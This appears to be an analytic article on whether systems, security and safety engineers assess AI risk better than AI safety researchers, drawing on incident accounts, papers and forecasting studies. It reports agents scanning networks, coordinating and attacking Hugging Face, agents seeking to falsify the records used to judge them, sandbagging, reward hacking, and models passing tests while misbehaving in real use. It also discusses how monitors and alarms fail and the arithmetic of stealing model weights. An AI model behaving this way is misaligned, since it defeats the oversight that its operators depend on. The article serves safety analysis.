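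Hall and Thompson also measured how well models detect misconduct, using transcripts that people had already labelled. When set to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability). Even then, people would have a lot to read. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, the model catches 80 of them and also flags 495 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. Hall and Thompson find such auditors very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every case.

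AI help looks more promising for finding weaknesses before a test begins. The agents in July found routes that OpenAI's engineers had missed, so a company could ask similar models to attack an empty copy of the test environment. When a model finds a way out, an engineer can check that it works. If the model finds nothing, the company learns less, because the model may not have looked hard enough or may have held back.

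Knowing about a weakness doesn't repair it, either. Barak gives the example of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Even with an excellent AI adviser, someone would still have to get the fix installed.

### When is specialisation enough?

Dividing the work answers the charge for a particular threat model when a few things are true of the people behind it:

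- The researchers write down what they assume about servers, accounts and networks, so that a specialist can mark each assumption as right, wrong or unknown.
- Someone who has run such systems reads the analysis before anyone relies on it. For a claim about one company, this person also has to see how that company's systems are really set up.
- The researchers know enough to recognise a question about infrastructure when they meet one. They could learn that much by reading.
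- The specialist learns what is unusual about the models. A network engineer who thinks of the agents as ordinary software may see no danger in a folder they can all write to.
- An objection can change the conclusion or stop a test, and someone repeats the review after important changes to the system or the model.

AI can help with most of this by listing hidden assumptions or suggesting questions for the specialist. It can't yet replace the specialist, because the researcher would have no good way to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently.

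Independent researchers often can't meet the second condition, because the facts are confidential. They can still state how their conclusion depends on those facts, for example by giving one estimate for a company whose inference servers can open outgoing connections and another for a company whose servers can't. An engineer at a given company can then check which estimate applies there without telling anyone outside.

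## Do systems, security and safety engineers judge AI risk better?

A specialist's review of a threat model helps only if the specialist notices what its author missed. Systems, security and safety engineers all know things that would improve an AI threat model, but they have also learned, usually for good reasons, to ignore some things that matter to AI risk. Critics of AI safety researchers tend to overlook this when they assume that these engineers would have done the analysis better.

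### Operators

Operators usually judge a service by the share of time it works, which they count in nines. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and four nines allows 53 minutes. In the discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an engineer with long experience of large cloud systems said that after about three nines, each further nine requires far greater sacrifices, including giving up new features and making changes slowly. People who ask AI companies for near-perfect safeguards should take these sacrifices into account.

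Measuring reliability by the percentage of time a system works makes sense when ten one-minute outages do about as much harm as one ten-minute outage, but it works badly for theft. A limit on outgoing traffic that works 99.9% of the time could be off for 8.8 hours a year, and a thief with a 1 Gbit/s connection could copy a 1 TB model in a little over two hours. The limit could therefore meet its target in the same year that someone stole the weights.

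Another commenter, who had built highly reliable distributed systems, pointed out that a data centre full of AIs allows redundancy that a single AI doesn't, because if 99.9% of them behave well, they can help catch the rest. Three independent checkers that each miss one violation in a thousand would all miss the same one only once in a billion. But copies of one model share their weights and training, so they may all overlook the same violation or pursue the same goal. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Operators know that servers with a shared power supply fail together, but they would need to learn from someone else what copies of a model have in common.

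### Security engineers

Many security engineers seem to give little thought to AI that works against its owner, though the idea shouldn't seem strange to people who assume that somebody is trying to break into their systems. A former official of Australia's cyber intelligence agency, who now runs a company that teaches AI security, has asked cybersecurity professionals what "AI security" means to them. They talked about using AI to attack or defend networks, securing the AI products their employers had bought, protecting AI companies from spies, and complying with regulations, but they didn't mention loss of control over advanced AI.

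The trainer thinks they are indifferent mainly because their employers pay them to stop ransomware and pass audits, not because they have considered the danger and rejected it. They also read different blogs and go to different conferences from AI safety researchers, and after more than a decade of vendors selling them supposedly revolutionary AI, they no longer believe the advertising. The trainer therefore advertises the course as help with compliance, then has the students train a model, build a system around it and manipulate it. By the end, according to the trainer, they are invariably alarmed about AI safety. This account comes from someone who sells the course and describes only people who signed up for it, but it suggests that the indifference may be fairly easy to change.

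Other security specialists are already worried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports urgent concern about catastrophic risks from AI among 111 national security experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, supported the survey. People who advise governments on security may also have little in common with people who defend a retailer's network.

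A security practitioner at a software company argues that part of the problem is where safety staff work, and that they should be wherever organisations use AI, not only at the companies that build it. Older industries offer precedents. Since 2011, American regulators have expected banks to manage the risk that their financial models are wrong, even if someone else built them. Airlines employ their own safety staff even though Boeing or Airbus made the aircraft. The argument is convincing for an agent that sorts hospital patients or approves loans, because its data and permissions exist only at the hospital or the bank. It is weaker for stolen weights and unsanctioned deployments inside AI companies, because a few companies hold the most valuable weights. The practitioner accepts that protecting those systems requires people who work inside the companies.

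The same practitioner describes a gap in the usual security methods. Many companies grant permissions "just in time", so that an account can open a file only when a task requires it. This confirms that the right agent is asking, but not what the agent will do with the file. With human staff, companies could rely on workplace rules and the threat of dismissal for much of that problem, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a model.

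### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's on-call staff traced the network scanning to its source, saw that the agents were messaging each other and let the run continue. This seems to have been good security work, but incomplete. Security staff practise tracing intruders through a network, but computers on a network exchange messages all day, so that practice wouldn't make messages alarming in themselves. A researcher who studied how models misbehave might have asked why these agents had begun to cooperate.

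One decision by a few people whose backgrounds OpenAI hasn't published is too little evidence to rank the professions. The agents' behaviour also surprised Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher.

A systems safety engineer, a third kind of expert, might have stopped the run without understanding the network or the model. One such engineer, who also campaigns about extinction risk, says AI companies should be able to say in advance who has the authority to halt a system, how much uncertainty is tolerable, and what happens to objections when there is commercial pressure to go ahead. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing an activity settles the first two. It also means the person on call no longer has to work out what the agents are doing before stopping them.

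### What do safety engineers think is missing?

Safety engineers have made this kind of criticism at length. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, responds to the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review by 96 experts. The review defines a system as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which would exclude OpenAI's on-call staff from the system that failed in June. Dobbe objects to this definition. He would include the users, the operators, their instructions and the organisation around them, because accidents often come from the way these interact.

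Dobbe also argues that the field confuses safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what it should, but that is neither sufficient nor necessary for the whole system to be safe. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help a malicious government persecute people. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights are still safe because crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes. A model's benchmark score therefore describes only one component and doesn't establish whether the whole system is safe.

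He borrows another idea from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which she calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so engineers under pressure tend to add another layer of software when they should reconsider the design. OpenAI's repair of 6 July fits this description fairly well, since the rebuilt server kept its route to the internet.

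Dobbe acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report recommends system safety, though not in its summary. He goes much further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron because nobody can say what is safe without knowing where people will use it. He suggests simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it is little help to someone estimating whether an agent could copy a model out of a data centre next year, because that model already exists.

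His examples also leave out the hardest case, in which a component works against the arrangements that are supposed to make up for its faults. A wrong weather forecast doesn't work against the pilot, but in July some agents looked for ways to falsify the records by which people would judge them.

### Is a threat model the wrong tool?

If safety engineers are right about the field's methods, threat models may be the wrong place to start. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile surroundings from harming the system. Threat modelling comes from security, so she considers it unsuited to measuring the harm an AI system might do. She recommends starting from hazards, which are conditions that can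 lead to harm, and rating each by its severity and probability. A threat model can then be part of that assessment.

Theft by a foreign state harms the system from outside, and a threat model is the obvious tool for analyzing it. The distinction between safety and security is harder to apply when an agent attacks the servers around it. This is a safety problem if the system is the model, because the harm is to things outside the model, but a security problem if the system is the company's network, because the agent is a hostile presence inside it. Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, before companies gave agents much access to their servers. Her warning is still useful, because an analyst who asks only who might attack will miss harm that nobody intends.

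Khlaaf also argues that getting a model to do what its developers intend is, in engineering terms, meeting a requirement, and that a system that meets its requirements can still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it from crossing a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. Alignment researchers could answer that a model which truly shared human values would care about the other driver too. Khlaaf replies that even well-intentioned specifications have unforeseen consequences, so someone has to look for them separately.

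Khlaaf also borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. It is a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. If OpenAI had written down the conditions its package repository was designed for, its staff could more easily have noticed that the hacking tests fell outside them.

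But Khlaaf acknowledges that safety engineering can't yet give the probability that a machine-learning model will do something harmful. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and they have rigorous methods for building conventional software. Those methods don't provide this probability because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it will learn.

### The risk matrix and the spare tyre

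The same thing happens when an engineer from another industry tries the calculation. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* is by an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but the article gives only the engineer's own opinions.

Oil companies place each danger on a grid by its yearly probability and its consequences. According to the engineer, the highest risk from a single source that they routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The engineer compares this limit with a 5 to 10% probability of human extinction, taken from a 2023 survey of AI experts, the low end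 of which is nearly 17,000 times as high.

The engineer very roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Even if the ban cut it by a factor of 100, the two measures together would lower the 5% risk only to 0.005%, still 17 times Compton's limit. This kind of calculation is a clear way to ask companies how much risk they think will remain after all their precautions. However, the 5% came from AI experts rather than from the grid, and the engineer says that traditional methods of risk assessment mostly fail for AI smarter than people. Refinery experience helps show what a given probability should mean for a decision, but the dispute is mostly about what the probability is.

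The article's distinction between evident and hidden failures is more useful for infrastructure. Drivers notice a flat tyre at once, but they may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Safeguard failures are often hidden. Suppose an alarm fails silently once every two years on average. If staff test it once a year and repair it when necessary, it will be out of order about a fifth of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 2%.

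AI companies could treat their traffic limits and alarms this way now. They could also test how their staff respond to an alarm. Khlaaf notes that AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful answers, whereas in cybersecurity it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. A staged attack at OpenAI might have revealed before June that an alert could reach the right people without stopping anything.

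Testing the model itself is different, because developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may get an honest model or one that is better at recognising tests. In the second case, the training has hidden a failure that used to be visible, and testing more often won't necessarily expose it.

### Which methods carry over?

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who once worked with people building missile guidance systems, was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam had called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made.

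The practices that Byrnes saw at his old firm depended on one another. Engineers knew exactly what a device was supposed to do and in what conditions. They understood it well enough to predict its behaviour from that of its parts, and they designed tests that produced many measurements to compare with those predictions. They took a mismatch to mean that their understanding was wrong, even if the device had passed. Colleagues used these methods on a component for the Parker Solar Probe. Nobody could have tried it out in the sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time the probe went there.

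Byrnes thinks this fails at the first step for an AI that could found and run a company by itself. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 that covered cloud computing, because that business didn't exist yet. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't help either, because a clever AI would find loopholes in the wording. If developers could make it follow the intent of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough.

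Still, Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the minimum for getting something right the first time. AIs will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to take power irreversibly, in conditions that, like the probe's, no test could reproduce. He says that nobody yet knows what the equivalent of those practices for AI would be.

One commenter suggested a partial solution using Leveson's methods. Engineers can specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible, rather than everything a system should do. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the dangerous state is being outdoors in a thunderstorm, so engineers design the system to avoid that state.

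This works well for infrastructure. If the unwanted outcome is that agents in a test reach the internet, the dangerous state is any connection from the sandbox to a machine with wider access. An engineer can look for that state without predicting what the agents will try to do. Byrnes's objection about loopholes doesn't apply in the same way, because the constraint is on the network rather than the AI's behavior. The method is much weaker when the agent's job requires the connection, because the company must then rely on the agent's behavior again.

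### An aircraft or a dishonest employee?

Some AI safety researchers think safety engineering is the wrong comparison for this last kind of risk. Safety engineering suits something like an aircraft, which has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and where the main task is to keep failures rare enough in realistic conditions. With AI, the danger may be concentrated in one model that nobody understands well and that has access to tools. Such a model is more like an insider threat, which is what security professionals call an employee who misuses legitimate access.

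If a part survives *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials suggest a rate below 0.1%. This assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that can tell tests from real work could pass all 3,000 trials and still misbehave in real work, just as an employee planning a theft can behave well while the manager is watching and steal when the manager is away.

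Companies guard against insider threats by limiting what one person can do alone, watching for unusual behaviour and requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions. All of these controls apply to agents with some changes. A second copy of the same model isn't really an independent approver. The agents in July weren't after money or revenge, so staff looking for the usual motives might not have recognised theirs. Unlike a company investigating an employee, researchers can put a model through nearly the same situation many times with small changes, as Anthropic did after its own incidents.

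The two approaches also set different standards. One critic of the insider comparison says that if a model is too opaque for a proper safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), the whole purpose of alignment research is to escape that situation. A defender replies that it may be possible to make a case for very powerful but opaque AIs that brings the risk down to around 1 to 5%. The defender calls that level horrifying but says it might be worth accepting if, say, a war were imminent. It is 100 to 500 times the tolerated probability of a single death at a refinery.

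Assessing the risk from an agent with real access to a company's systems requires both safety and security engineers, as well as someone who can judge when a model's good behaviour is reliable evidence that it is safe. Safety engineers can identify which states of a data centre are dangerous and who should be able to stop a test, and security engineers are used to dealing with adversarial components.

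### Do experts make better forecasts?

Several studies have compared how well specialists and superforecasters judge risks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. None of the studies singles out people who have run servers, so they test the more general idea that hands-on knowledge improves forecasts.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Overall, experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On AI progress the experts did better, though both groups were too cautious:

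| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave two and a half times as much probability to what happened. Better language models contributed to all four results, so this is closer to one success than four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier series of forecasts with a similar pattern. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and in the second year their forecasts were still too low, while those of machine-learning researchers had improved.

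In the tournament, asking several people improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters from the right profession. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Extending the current trend also beat the individual forecasters. At least for questions of this kind, a company might do better with the median of twenty people's estimates than with one excellent engineer's estimate.

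Hands-on experience did worst in a study of biology. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report what 77 people had predicted:

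| | Would succeed with the internet only | Would succeed with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between. The actual percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77. If the virologists' median forecast had been right, about 31 people in the group with AI would have succeeded.

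People have long argued about whether someone needs to work in a laboratory to judge biological weapons. Laboratory experience should help most in judging whether beginners can do the work, but in this study it didn't. Perhaps people who have found a procedure easy for years forget how hard it was to learn. An experienced hacker could overestimate an amateur in the same way. But the study included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

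Biologists have also underestimated AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent said after 2030, but the researchers then found that existing models had already done it. So specialists have underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it helps beginners in the lab, and counting their years of experience would not reveal either mistake.

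The evidence is thinner for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals and many of them worried about catastrophe. They predicted that the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, would rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but it reached 82%. Their error on hacking stands out because they came close on several other tests. However, nobody asked a comparable group of security engineers to make the same predictions.

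*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in 2025 about programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. The median respondent's probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find the rare flaws such worms need. The experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. The sample was small, and the published summary combines the two groups, so it doesn't show whether a career in security affected the answers.

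Short-term accuracy may not reveal much about the largest risks anyway. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term dangers. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compares the views of 22 people in two groups, a worried group made up of domain experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The researchers chose both groups for their opinions, so the gap doesn't show that experts in general are more worried.

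AI experts and superforecasters are much closer on nearer dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The most common expectations were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, both subjects that systems and security engineers know well. The median expert also expected the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion for 2025. The FBI's figure will provide an early check on these forecasts, but the panel consisted of AI experts, not people who have defended a network.
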